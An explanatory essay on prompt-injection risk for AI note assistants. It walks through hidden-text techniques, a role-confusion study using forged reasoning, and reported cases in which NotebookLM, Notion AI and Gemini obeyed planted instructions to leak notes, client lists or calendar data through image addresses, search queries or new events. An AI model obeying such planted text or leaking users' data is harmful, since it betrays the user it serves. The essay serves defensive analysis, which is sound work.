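# Does limiting an AI assistant to trusted text make it secure?

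## Why might limiting an assistant to trusted text seem to make it secure?

An AI assistant is a language model and the software that feeds it text and carries out its requests. Several note-taking programs now offer an assistant that searches a person's notes and answers questions from them. Because such an assistant acts on what it reads, an attacker who can add to that text may be able to steer it. A common precaution is to let the assistant read only from a trusted source, meaning one whose text the user or developer has decided to treat as safe. For an individual, the obvious choice is their note collection, meaning the stored notes, files and attachments that the assistant may read. This precaution assumes that a person's own notes cannot contain an attack.

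A hypothetical user has 4,000 notes and typed 3,000 of them. The other 1,000 contain text that other people wrote, which the user clipped from web pages, pasted from messages, attached as files or received from colleagues. The user calls all 4,000 "my notes", and the assistant searches them together.

### How the assistant answers a question

Suppose the owner asks when the lease on a flat ends and how much notice the landlord needs. The software first searches the collection. *RAG Chat*, a plug-in for the Obsidian note-taking program, indexes the notes for full-text search, picks out the passages that best match the question, sends them to a language model of the user's choice and displays the answer with links to the notes. Microsoft describes a similar sequence for its 365 Copilot, which adds text from files to the user's request before sending it to the model. Copilot's software then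 processes the model's response and can generate commands at this stage.

For the lease question, the software might retrieve a reminder that the owner typed, an email from the landlord that the owner pasted in, and a paragraph from a clipped article on tenancy law. It combines these with the question and the developer's standing instructions to form the context, which is all the text the model sees when it produces an answer. The model then writes an answer or calls a tool, a function such as searching the web, editing a page or sending a message. If it calls a tool, the software runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, point out that this accumulation helps with multi-step tasks but also places the user's words, the model's reasoning and outside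 content close together in the same text.

A chat window shows the user separate turns, but the model receives one continuous string. The landlord's email and the owner's reminder reach the model in the same form, and any heading that identifies their sources is also text in that string.

### Instructions and data

Prompt injection is an attack in which text supplied to a model makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's. In *SoK*, a survey of how people construct these attacks, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is data such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and web pages. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types their instructions into u. In indirect prompt injection,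 those instructions are in part of d, and the user may not know they are there.

A private note assistant has one user, who has no reason to attack it, so the relevant attacks are indirect. In an indirect attack, the attacker puts text, called a planted instruction, in a note, file or memory that the assistant reads. (Memory is text that the assistant stores about the user and reuses in later conversations.) For example, a job candidate might submit a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve the application, which a recruiter's assistant then reads when it scores the CV.

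Databases have long had a related weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a fragment of database language into, say, a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after that attack because both mix trusted and untrusted content. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, because the defence against SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values users supply, so the database never runs a value as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before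 it, whether they express an order or a fact. David C therefore expects some risk of prompt injection to remain after protective measures are applied, and advises against using a language model in a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

Developers partly make up for the missing separation by dividing the string with role tags, which label each stretch of text as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning, its answer, or a tool's output. Training then teaches the model to give each role a different level of authority. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the user's message has medium authority, while retrieved documents, uploaded files and tool outputs have none. If models followed this scheme reliably, an order inside the landlord's email would be harmless, because the model would treat it as information about the email and wouldn't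 obey it.

### The role-confusion study

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models assign roles to text according to its tags. They built role probes, classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on passages of ordinary web text, wrapping a copy of each passage in each of five role tags. The words were identical in every copy, so a probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

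They then applied a probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with correct tags and 83% with every tag removed. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so the writing style outweighed the label. In a larger test with 200 conversations and four models, text written by users still scored between 76% and 88% as user text when the researchers put it inside tool tags. An instruction planted in a note would be in a similar position, because it would be worded like a user's command but labeled as retrieved data.

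To connect these scores with behaviour, Ye and colleagues devised an attack that imitates the most trusted role, the model's own reasoning. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and added to each one a forged passage of reasoning that concluded the request was permissible. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the plain requests. Adding the forgeries raised the average success rate to about 60%. Forgeries with absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

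Next, the researchers had another model reword each forgery so that it kept its argument but no longer resembled the target model's reasoning. The average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing just the stock phrase "The user" lowered it by 19 percentage points.

Those requests came through the chat, from an attacker acting as the user. Damianakis and Psounis would call many of them jailbreaks, which attack a model's safety training, rather than injections, which override someone else's instructions. The fall from 61% to 10% is good evidence that style can determine how a model treats a passage, but it does not measure how often a command in a stored note would succeed.

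Another experiment in the study is closer to the note assistant. The researchers hid a fixed command, to upload a file of secrets, in web pages that an assistant had to summarise. They varied only the text around the command, using 212 templates, some of which stated that the next words came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose with the probe's estimate that the command was user text, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. The pattern also held among templates that all claimed to carry the user's words, which makes it harder to attribute the result to that claim alone.

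The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. In a plain-language account of the work, Ye and colleagues add that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They attribute this to training that makes models distrust text resembling their own reasoning, and doubt that the models have become better at perceiving roles. Either way, a label inside the context cannot give a developer certainty, so keeping hostile text out of the context starts to look like the better plan.

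### The claim as an argument

Written out in steps, the case for the notes-only assistant runs as follows.

1. An attacker who wants to inject must get text into the context.
2. Apart from the developer's instructions and the user's own request, the notes are the only text that enters the context.
3. The user wrote all the notes.
4. Therefore no attacker can inject.
5. Prompt injection is the only serious risk.
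6. Therefore the assistant is secure.

The argument is valid, provided that neither the user nor the developer is the attacker. The premise that an attacker must get text into the context is true by the definition of prompt injection. The other premises are open to doubt.

Depending on how the developer built the software, the assistant may read more than the notes. Its context may also contain tool results, stored memory and messages from other AI systems. A web search, for example, brings in text from outside the notes. The owner can also paste a stranger's paragraph into the question.

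The premise about authorship is false for the invented collection, because other people wrote the text of 1,000 notes. A defender of the restriction can still make the weaker argument that the owner chose to keep the outside material and that very few of the people who wrote it had any interest in attacking an assistant. That may be enough for many purposes. However, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists teams that query their own internal documents among those exposed to prompt injection. It reasons that a poisoned document can insert instructions into the responses.

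*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) catalogues many serious risks besides prompt injection. For example, systems that retrieve documents may use stale material or return files that the person asking should not see. The survey also counts a weakness as a vulnerability if someone triggers it by accident. Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues mention cases in which Anthropic's Claude produced text that sounded like a user's command and later treated it as a real one.

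### Lower risk and a security boundary

The restriction has some value because an unrestricted assistant reads a lot of text that strangers can influence. Microsoft lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and attachments among the sources for Copilot's answers. Anyone who knows an email address can send text to an assistant that reads the mailbox. On the open web, according to figures that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a scan of 1.2 billion addresses found more than 12,000 injections, and Google measured a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026. A notes-only assistant does not read this material unless somebody adds it to the collection. If the restriction worked perfectly, it would also remove one part of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a means of sending data out.

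The restriction also slows attackers down. In two public competitions, only about 2% of the distinct attacks submitted succeeded, and David C expects attackers to need several tries before an attack works. An attacker who can reach the assistant only through a note gets few tries and little feedback, because the owner may never save the note and the search may never retrieve it. Natanzi and Tang accordingly include lists of approved sources among the defences against attackers who control outside content, along with provenance labels (records of where a text came from), filtering and limits on what the assistant may do.

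All of this lowers the risk, but a security boundary is a stronger protection, a limit that holds even against someone trying to cross it. Microsoft makes this distinction in its criteria for deciding which flaws in Windows deserve a security update. It defines a boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. For instance, an ordinary program cannot read or alter the data of the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a researcher finds a way across and the flaw is severe enough, Microsoft intends to fix it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries, anyway?* relays a similar definition from the Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich, who describes a boundary as a wall that code and data cannot pass unless a security policy authorises it.

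Microsoft keeps a separate list of "defense-in-depth" features, which give useful protection but may have limitations by design. By default, Microsoft does not issue a security update when someone finds a way around one of them. The list includes Mark of the Web, which is meant to stop active content downloaded from the web from gaining extra privileges on the local machine. A clipped note poses a similar problem, because it puts outside material in a place the owner regards as private.

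A notes-only setting can offer real protection. If the software gives the assistant no way to fetch web pages, nothing written in a note can make it fetch one. But this only limits where the assistant reads, and the notes may already contain an attacker's text. A user can paste a stranger's words into them, and no security policy has to approve it.

The two standards can lead to very different conclusions about the 4,000-note collection. The web scan found roughly one injection for every 100,000 addresses. If all 1,000 outside notes were pages the owner had clipped at random from those addresses, the chance that the collection held even one injection would be about 1%, which many owners would accept. But this estimate assumes random clipping, so it doesn't apply if someone who knows what this owner collects prepares a page or file for the owner to save.

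## How does other people's text get into a user's own notes?

The owner of the 4,000 notes could call them "my notes" because he or she stores them, chose to save them, or wrote them. All three reasons are true of the 3,000 typed notes, but often only some are true of the other 1,000.

| Item | Who stores it | Who chose to save it | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed reminder | The owner | The owner | The owner |
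| Clipped article | The owner | The owner | The website's author, and perhaps people who commented |
| Page in a shared folder | The owner's team | A colleague | The colleague, or someone the colleague copied |
| Calendar invitation | The owner | Nobody, if the import is automatic | The sender |

Whether a note can carry an attack depends only on the last column. A planted instruction works through its wording, which stays the same when the text moves to the owner's disk. Storage matters for other risks, such as file theft. Choosing what to save gives some protection, since an owner who notices a strange command on a web page probably won't clip it, but this doesn't help with commands the owner misses.

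A web page saved as a note looks the same to the file system as a note the user typed, according to *The Second Dimension*, a blog post by the company Polleo.ai about its AI plug-in for Obsidian.

### The routes into a collection

A web clipper is a browser extension that saves a page as a note. By default, Obsidian's clipper tries to save only the main article, or just the passage the user has selected or highlighted. The user sees a tidy article, which the model receives as Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. The model sometimes also receives details about the page that the clipper stores with the note.

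Defuddle, the open-source software that extracts the article, removes menus and sidebars. By default it also removes elements that the page's style rules switch off, which would stop some planted instructions but perhaps not the most common kinds. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which reports the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses mentioned earlier, found 281 instructions in elements that style rules had switched off and 2,397 in a colour close to the background. Defuddle's documentation mentions the first method of hiding text but not the second. If text in a near-background colour survives, converting the page to Markdown removes the colour, so the text appears in the note as an ordinary sentence. The owner could spot it only by rereading the clipping.

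When someone copies a paragraph from a web page into their notes, they may also copy hidden text, such as white text between the visible lines or characters that have no visible shape. The model receives all of this text, even though the user sees only the paragraph they wanted.

When a user opens a PDF attachment in their notes, they see the rendered page, while the model usually receives text that software has extracted from the file. The two can differ greatly, as an experiment described below shows.

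**Shared pages.** The assistant retrieves the current version of a shared page, which anyone with editing rights may have changed since the owner last opened it. Limiting access to colleagues helps only if every colleague, and every document they copy from, is harmless. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that trusts all emails sent from inside an organisation, including those from an attacker inside it.

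**Imported mail and calendar entries** can arrive without the owner choosing to add them. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine described a phishing email that the security company Barracuda had analysed. The recipient saw what looked like ordinary internal correspondence with a password-protected attachment. An assistant would also receive a hidden instruction that could make it present the message as legitimate or urgent. The "From" and "To" fields contained the same address, so a program that imported the email could list the owner as its author.

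Calendar entries work similarly. The owner sees a meeting, but the model receives the invitation's full text. According to Search Engine Journal, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair planted instructions in Google Calendar invitations, emails and the titles of shared documents. Google's assistant Gemini read the instructions when the user asked for a summary of their schedule. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that such an attack may work even without direct input from the user.

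Meeting transcripts include the words of everyone who spoke. The user usually reads a summary or skims the transcript for a decision, but the model may receive the whole thing. A participant could insert an instruction just by saying it aloud, because speech-recognition software would transcribe it with everything else.

Images saved in a user's notes can contain other people's text. The model receives either the image itself or the words that text-recognition software finds in it, which may include print too faint for a person to notice. By default, Obsidian's clipper saves a link to each image instead of a copy, so whoever controls the web address can replace the image after the user has saved the note.

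An assistant that writes notes or stores memories can add a further route by copying outside text into them.

### How text can be invisible to a reader

A PDF specifies the position, size and colour of its characters, so a sentence in white 3-point type on a white page is invisible to someone viewing the page. Extraction software typically keeps the characters and discards their appearance, so the hidden sentence looks like any other in the extracted text.

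Someone writing a web page or an HTML email can hide text in a source code comment, which browsers don't display, or place it off the screen or behind another element. An attacker can also use zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. They can insert these into a suspicious phrase so that a filter fails to match it, or encode a message in a sequence of them.

Chang and colleagues define text as hidden only relative to a particular view. For example, a comment in a web page's source doesn't appear in the browser but is easy to read in the source. To see what the assistant will receive from a PDF, an owner should therefore check the extracted text, because even a careful reading of the page may not reveal hidden text.

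Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested this difference with two PDFs of an algebra quiz. They looked identical, each with five questions and an optional challenge, but the second had invisible additions in its text layer, the text that software extracts. One was a sixth problem, to solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0. Others asked an AI solver to identify its provider and version, to deal with a request for a cryptographic signature and to reproduce a phrase from *The Shining*.

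Howard gave each file to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both answered the ordinary quiz as expected. With the altered quiz, both also solved the sixth problem, correctly finding t = 3 and t = 8. Neither followed the signing request, reproduced the phrase, or visibly answered the question about its identity. Claude wrote that the extra problem was missing from the printed page and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex solved this problem even though it wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions.

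Howard ran each combination only once and did not control how either assistant processed the PDF. The four answer sheets show that invisible text can reach a model and change its work, but they are too few to give a failure rate. They also suggest that hidden text may be more effective when it resembles the rest of the document. If the landlord's PDF contained an invisible sentence giving a longer notice period, the assistant might report that period as part of the lease, even though the sentence contained no command.

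### How often real documents contain hidden instructions

The most detailed figures come from job applications. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ. They used software to find text that was tiny, camouflaged or otherwise nearly invisible, then had a language model judge whether each passage was an attempt at manipulation. They flagged 2,030 resumes, about 1%.

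In more than 90% of the flagged resumes, the hidden text was a list of skills, invented experience or similar material, with no instruction. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection, but the narrower definition used here requires an instruction. Commands appeared in 9.5% of the flagged resumes in one dataset and 4.3% in the other, which is about 140 resumes in total, or one in 1,400. Search Engine Journal gives the share of resumes with hidden instructions as 1% in a heading, although its article explains that most of those resumes contain no instruction.

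These figures could be too high or too low. A manual check suggests that about 14% of the resumes the software flagged were false alarms. The software may also have missed some hidden text, which is why Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound. They found no hidden text in 100 resumes that had passed as clean, but a sample of that size could easily miss a rare problem.

Applicants also hid text in resumes before language models were widely used for screening, probably to influence keyword searches. In the dataset that covers the longer period, between 0.6% and 0.8% of resumes from 2019 to 2023 contained hidden text. The share reached about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

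There is a count of academic preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) that contain hidden instructions, but not the share of preprints that do. *Nikkei Asia* reported in July 2025 that some authors were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, then searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Authors can insert an instruction while a paper is under review and delete it before publication, so the search could find only instructions that had not been removed.

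404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes one case from July 2026. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, hid instructions in a court filing telling any AI model to agree with it. The instructions were in 3-point white type, and someone working for the court noticed the extra white space. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's finding that the instructions affected no ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. The judge still withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, and warned that an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report could carry the same kind of attack. A lawyer would normally keep these in their own case files.

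Barracuda gave no figure for how widespread the October phishing campaign was, although its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. Barracuda has counted more than a million phishing emails with hidden text, according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026). But that text was harmless filler meant to fool security filters, so the count is weak evidence of how common planted instructions are.

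### Why these rates do not apply to ordinary clippings

Job applicants, paper authors and litigants all want a favourable decision, and they can guess that an AI system may help make it. People who write recipes or travel articles usually have no such motive, so the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues is a better guide to ordinary clippings. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million. This is a lower bound, because they searched for known phrases and would have missed instructions in other languages or unfamiliar wording.

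Resumes with hidden commands were nearly ninety times as common, at about 700 per million. The two studies used different detection methods, so the comparison is rough, but applicants' motive would explain a higher rate in resumes. Khodayari and colleagues also found higher rates on some kinds of sites where money is at stake, including job-listing and shopping sites.

Even the web figure overstates the danger to a note owner, because few of these instructions concerned private notes. The largest group was meant to make AI systems produce nonsense, and others were meant to stop them from reusing a site's content or to reveal that a visitor was a bot. Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected from all their sources were meant to obtain secrets. In its own scan, Google also found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, with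 few sophisticated attacks.

A recruiter who keeps 1,000 applications should therefore start from the resume figures, while someone who clips 1,000 recipes should start from the web figure.

### The chance that a collection contains a planted instruction

Let p be the probability that any one of the 1,000 outside notes carries a planted instruction, and assume that the notes are independent. Each note is clean with probability 1 − p, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^1000. The chance of at least one planted instruction is

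1 − (1 − p)^1000.

| Value of p | Basis | Chance of at least one in 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 1,000,000 | Web pages, from Khodayari and colleagues | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Assumed | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,400 | Resumes with hidden commands, calculated from Zhang and colleagues | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Assumed | 63% |

A tiny risk per note can therefore become a substantial risk for the whole collection as the owner saves more outside notes. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance rises from 9.5% with 1,000 outside notes to 39% with 5,000.

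Real notes are not fully independent, because a site operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages. The 9,676 pages in the web scan came from only 285 hosts. Suppose the owner clipped ten pages from each of 100 sites, and each site had a 1 in 1,000 chance of planting an instruction on all its pages. The chance that the collection contained a planted instruction would be 9.5%, compared with 63% if the pages were independent, but a collection that had one affected page would probably have ten.

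### From presence to effect

A planted instruction in the collection does nothing until the assistant retrieves it. The model must then obey it, and the result must be able to cause some effect. The overall probability is the product of four terms, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(effect) = P(present) × P(retrieved) × P(obeyed) × P(able to cause an effect).

**Retrieval.** A question about the lease will probably not bring up a clipped recipe, so an instruction in the recipe would stay out of the context. But the note remains in the collection, and the search could select it for any later question. The note may also preserve an instruction that has since disappeared from the original page. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, they could no longer find about a third of the instructions that had been in ordinary page elements.

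Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the planted instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received its HTML. The HTML can reveal that a passage was hidden, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. Clipped articles and extracted PDFs reach a note assistant in a form much closer to plain text.

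Results vary widely with the wording and the task. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the instructions found in preprints and could not show that it worked, because the model reviewed the paper positively even without it. When 404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT, the model ruled against him and, when asked, said it had noticed the instruction and ignored it. But Search Engine Journal reports that Federico Torrielli and colleagues used instructions they designed themselves to steer reviews by ChatGPT and Gemini in a positive direction more than 98% of the time.

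An instruction to send a file does nothing if the assistant has no tool for sending files. An instruction to change an answer needs no tool, but it causes harm only if someone relies on the answer.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the collection has a 9.5% chance of containing a planted instruction. If the search has a 20% chance of retrieving it within a year, the model obeys 3.9% of the time, and half of the obeyed instructions can cause an effect, then the chance of an effect that year is 0.095 × 0.20 × 0.039 × 0.5, or about 1 in 2,700. Only the 3.9% comes from an experiment, so the result is an illustration, not an estimate for any real collection.

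These odds do not apply to a targeted attack. An attacker who knows the owner is looking for a flat could send a lease that the owner will almost certainly save. The attacker could word the planted passage so that the assistant retrieves it when the owner asks about the notice period, and test it on popular models before sending it.

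## What can a planted instruction do once the assistant reads it?

How much damage a planted instruction can do depends on what the surrounding software lets the assistant read, change or send. If the assistant can only display an answer, an attacker can change the answer. If it can also edit a shared page or contact a website, the attacker may be able to obtain the owner's private notes.

Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to an attacker. It requires an outbound channel, which is any way for data to leave the user's control. An email tool is an obvious channel, but researchers have also taken data out of document assistants through pictures, web searches and calendar entries, which few users would expect to send data.

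Most of the attacks described here were demonstrations by researchers. Each one is good evidence that a product had a flaw at the time, but we can learn little from them about how often an attack would succeed. The vendors have since changed the products.

### Misleading the user with text alone

Even if the assistant for the 4,000 notes has no tools and shows its answers as plain text, without pictures or links, an instruction in the landlord's email could make it give the wrong notice period or leave out a clause that lets the tenant end the lease early. The owner wanted to avoid rereading the lease, so they may well accept the answer. If the program also lists the notes it used, the owner can check a false figure against the lease. An omission is harder to catch, because nothing in the answer suggests that a clause is missing.

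An instruction planted in an uploaded file can control an assistant's answers. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, a 2024 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He tested NotebookLM, a Google program that lets people upload files and ask a language model about them. He uploaded a list of customers containing an instruction he had planted, and when he asked to see the customers, the program printed a message he had chosen. He adds that an attacker could also make the program invent rows or drop real ones from the list.

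Criminals have tried something similar by email. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, describes a message from Barracuda's phishing research, mentioned earlier. Hidden text told any AI system summarising the email to add a priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. Asking for a summary of the inbox would be enough to trigger the instruction. The assistant would not need access to the company's bank account, because an employee who trusted the summary would make the change.

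The recipient might have ignored the same request had it appeared in the email itself. Apollo Raines, a software developer quoted by Arntz, thinks people have learned to distrust email but not yet their assistants. That is plausible, but the email is evidence only of an attempt. Arntz writes that an employee could end up paying the attacker but reports no case of this happening. He also notes that the hidden text reaches the model only if the email program passes it on. The emails did not target a flaw in one product, so no single vendor could issue a fix.

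An answer can also contain a link that sends private data to the attacker when the user clicks it. Rehberger gives the example of a link that invites the user to log in again and contains the data in its address. The user can decline to click, but has no such choice when the browser contacts the attacker's server automatically.

### How an image can carry data out

Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, which the program displays as formatted text. To include a picture, the model writes a web address with a few marks around it. The user's browser then requests the picture from the server at that address.

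An image address can include text after the server's name, and the server can record the whole address. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction that makes the assistant write an image address for the attacker's server with private data at the end. When the browser requests the image, the server records the data, even if it has no image to send back.

Rehberger used this channel in NotebookLM. He imagined a company whose customers can edit their own profile descriptions, and he put an instruction in the description of one customer, Sarah. An employee receives the customer list, uploads it and asks to see Sarah's record. When Rehberger did this, NotebookLM displayed an image whose URL contained the email address and code of the customer in the row above, and his server received both.

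He then tried it with two files, the customer list and a document of internal sales figures. The instruction was in the customer list, but NotebookLM put the sales figures for the United States and Germany into the image address. So someone who controlled one field in one file could get data from another file they had never seen.

The owner of the 4,000 notes would have the same problem, because an instruction in one clipped article could make the assistant send the article's author a note that the owner had typed.

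Rehberger reported the flaw to Google on 4 December 2023. Google confirmed it but still had no protection in place 132 days later, so he published his findings. The attack still worked shortly before publication, though less reliably than at first. By 19 April 2024 Google had stopped the leak through images, but Rehberger knew of no solution to prompt injection itself, so a planted instruction could presumably still alter the assistant's answers.

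### The Notion edit that came before approval

People and companies use Notion to keep notes, documents and databases. Its assistant, Notion AI, can edit these pages. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use such an edit to steal the contents of a page, even though Notion asked the user for approval.

The attack in PromptArmor's *Notion AI* starts with a job applicant's resume, a PDF with an instruction in white 1-point type on a white background. A white square also covers the text. The user uploads the resume and asks Notion AI to help update the notes on the candidate in a hiring tracker, a page with a list of applicants and comments about them. To carry out this ordinary request, the assistant needs to read both the resume and the tracker.

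The instruction made Notion AI collect all the text in the tracker, add it to an address on the attacker's server, and insert an image with that address into the page. The rest happened in this order:

1. Notion saved the edit.
2. The user's browser requested the image and so sent the tracker's text to the attacker.
3. Notion asked the user whether they trusted the external site.

Rejecting the edit at that point made no difference because the attacker already had the data, which included salary expectations, feedback on candidates, details of the role and the company's diversity hiring goals. An approval step can protect data only if the software waits for the user's answer before doing anything the user might refuse, including displaying a preview.

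Before the assistant read an uploaded document, Notion had another language model scan it and warn the user if it seemed malicious. PromptArmor argues that a planted instruction could persuade this model that a document is safe, but did not focus on getting past it. The demonstration is therefore better evidence about the outbound channel than about how many such resumes would have reached the assistant unnoticed. PromptArmor also points out that an attacker could put the instruction in a web page, a Notion page or a connected source such as Notion Mail, none of which appeared to be scanned. Most of the 1,000 outside notes would fall into one of these groups.

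Notion Mail had a related flaw. Its assistant drafts emails and could place images from outside addresses in a draft. If a user asked for an email based on one trusted page and one untrusted page, an instruction in the untrusted page could make the assistant send out the contents of the trusted one. PromptArmor considers this assistant less exposed than Notion AI because it appeared to read only the Notion sources that the user named. The user could still name a page with a planted instruction, but the assistant would not read instructions in pages the user hadn't named.

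PromptArmor reported the attack on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, which sorts reports of security flaws for other companies. HackerOne's staff closed the report as "not applicable" on 29 December, apparently before anyone at Notion had seen it. PromptArmor published its account on 7 January 2026, and Notion got in touch the same day. That night Notion corrected the way it handled the assistant's edits, and it confirmed the fix on 8 January.

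### A search tool that accepts web addresses

Others had taken data out of Notion before PromptArmor did. In September 2025, Notion released version 3.0 with AI agents, assistants that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. By the next day, Abi Raghuram had published an attack on them. The security company CodeIntegrity staged the demonstration, which Willison describes in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* and The Decoder in *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025).

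The attacker again hid white text on a white background in a PDF, this time presented as a report on customer feedback. The user uploaded it and asked the agent for a summary. The hidden text resembled an internal work instruction and described the attacker's server as one of the company's own systems. It instructed the agent to read the company's client list and put every client's name, company and annual revenue into a single line of text. The agent was then to add that line to the address of the attacker's server and enter the result in its web search tool. The agent complied, and the attacker could read the client list in the server's records. The agent's model was Claude Sonnet 4, which was among the most capable at the time.

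Every web search sends a query out as well as bringing text in, which a developer may overlook. A query made of ordinary words goes to a search company, and an attacker will not normally see it. But Notion's search tool also accepted complete web addresses, so the agent could send its query to a server the attacker had chosen. Willison suggested removing this feature as a short-term fix. He warned that Notion's connections to other services, including GitHub, Gmail and Jira, might provide more ways to send data out, and that the users who decide whether to enable them are unlikely to understand the danger.

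Notion responded within days. According to The Decoder, it improved its detection of hidden instructions, including those in attached files, and began to ask for approval before an agent opened a suspicious link or one that the model had written. It also let administrators switch off the agents' web access. Switching off web access would have stopped this attack, but not the one that PromptArmor demonstrated in January, in which the user's browser contacted the attacker's server and the assistant did not need to search the web.

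Notion tells customers that no system offers perfect protection. It also advises them to check files before uploading, especially files from strangers, but this is of little help against hidden text.

### Writing where the attacker can read

An owner might respond to these attacks by blocking every outside address, so that the assistant can't load images or search the web. Data can still leave if the assistant can write somewhere the attacker can read.

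The security company Miggo demonstrated this in January 2026 with Gemini and Google Calendar. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes its findings at length. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in the description. The instruction has no effect until the victim asks Gemini an everyday question, such as whether they are free on Saturday, and Gemini loads the relevant events, including the attacker's.

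The instruction made Gemini summarise all the victim's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, and put the summary in the description of a new calendar event. Gemini then told the victim, "it's a free time slot," a reply the attacker had written in advance to make the conversation look normal.

Whether the attacker can read the summary depends on the calendar's settings. Miggo states that the new event was visible to the attacker in many company calendars, where colleagues can often see one another's entries. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* leaves out this condition and describes the event as accessible to the attacker. The attack would be much less useful against someone whose calendar no one else can see.

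Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, points out that the planted text was ordinary. A user might well ask Gemini to summarise a day's meetings or create an event, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrases would have little to find. The request was harmful because of who had written it and where the summary went. In the role-confusion experiments described earlier, models followed a planted command more often when they represented it as the user's own words, which suggests another advantage for the attacker.

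The Hacker News quotes Eliyahu as saying the attack needed no direct user interaction. That is true in that the victim did not have to open or accept the invitation. The attack still required the victim to ask a question about the calendar, but people who use a calendar assistant do this all the time. Google confirmed the flaw after Miggo reported it and has since addressed it.

The Hacker News also reports that researchers at the security company Praetorian extracted developers' instructions from assistants by having the assistants write them, in encoded form, into form fields. The researchers concluded that data could leak through any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to, even if the developer has locked down the chat window.

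A shared folder would be the obvious place to leak data from the 4,000-note collection. If the assistant can edit pages there, an instruction in a colleague's note could make it copy the owner's private notes into one of them, where everyone with access to the folder could read them. The data would never leave the software the owner regards as safe, and no unfamiliar web address would appear.

### Searching a whole workplace

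An attacker can steal only what the assistant can read. In the lease example, the software put three passages into the context, so an instruction in the landlord's email could expose the other two and anything else in the conversation, which would be embarrassing at worst. But if the assistant can run further searches on its own, the attacker can instruct it to look for bank details or medical letters, which puts all 4,000 notes at risk.

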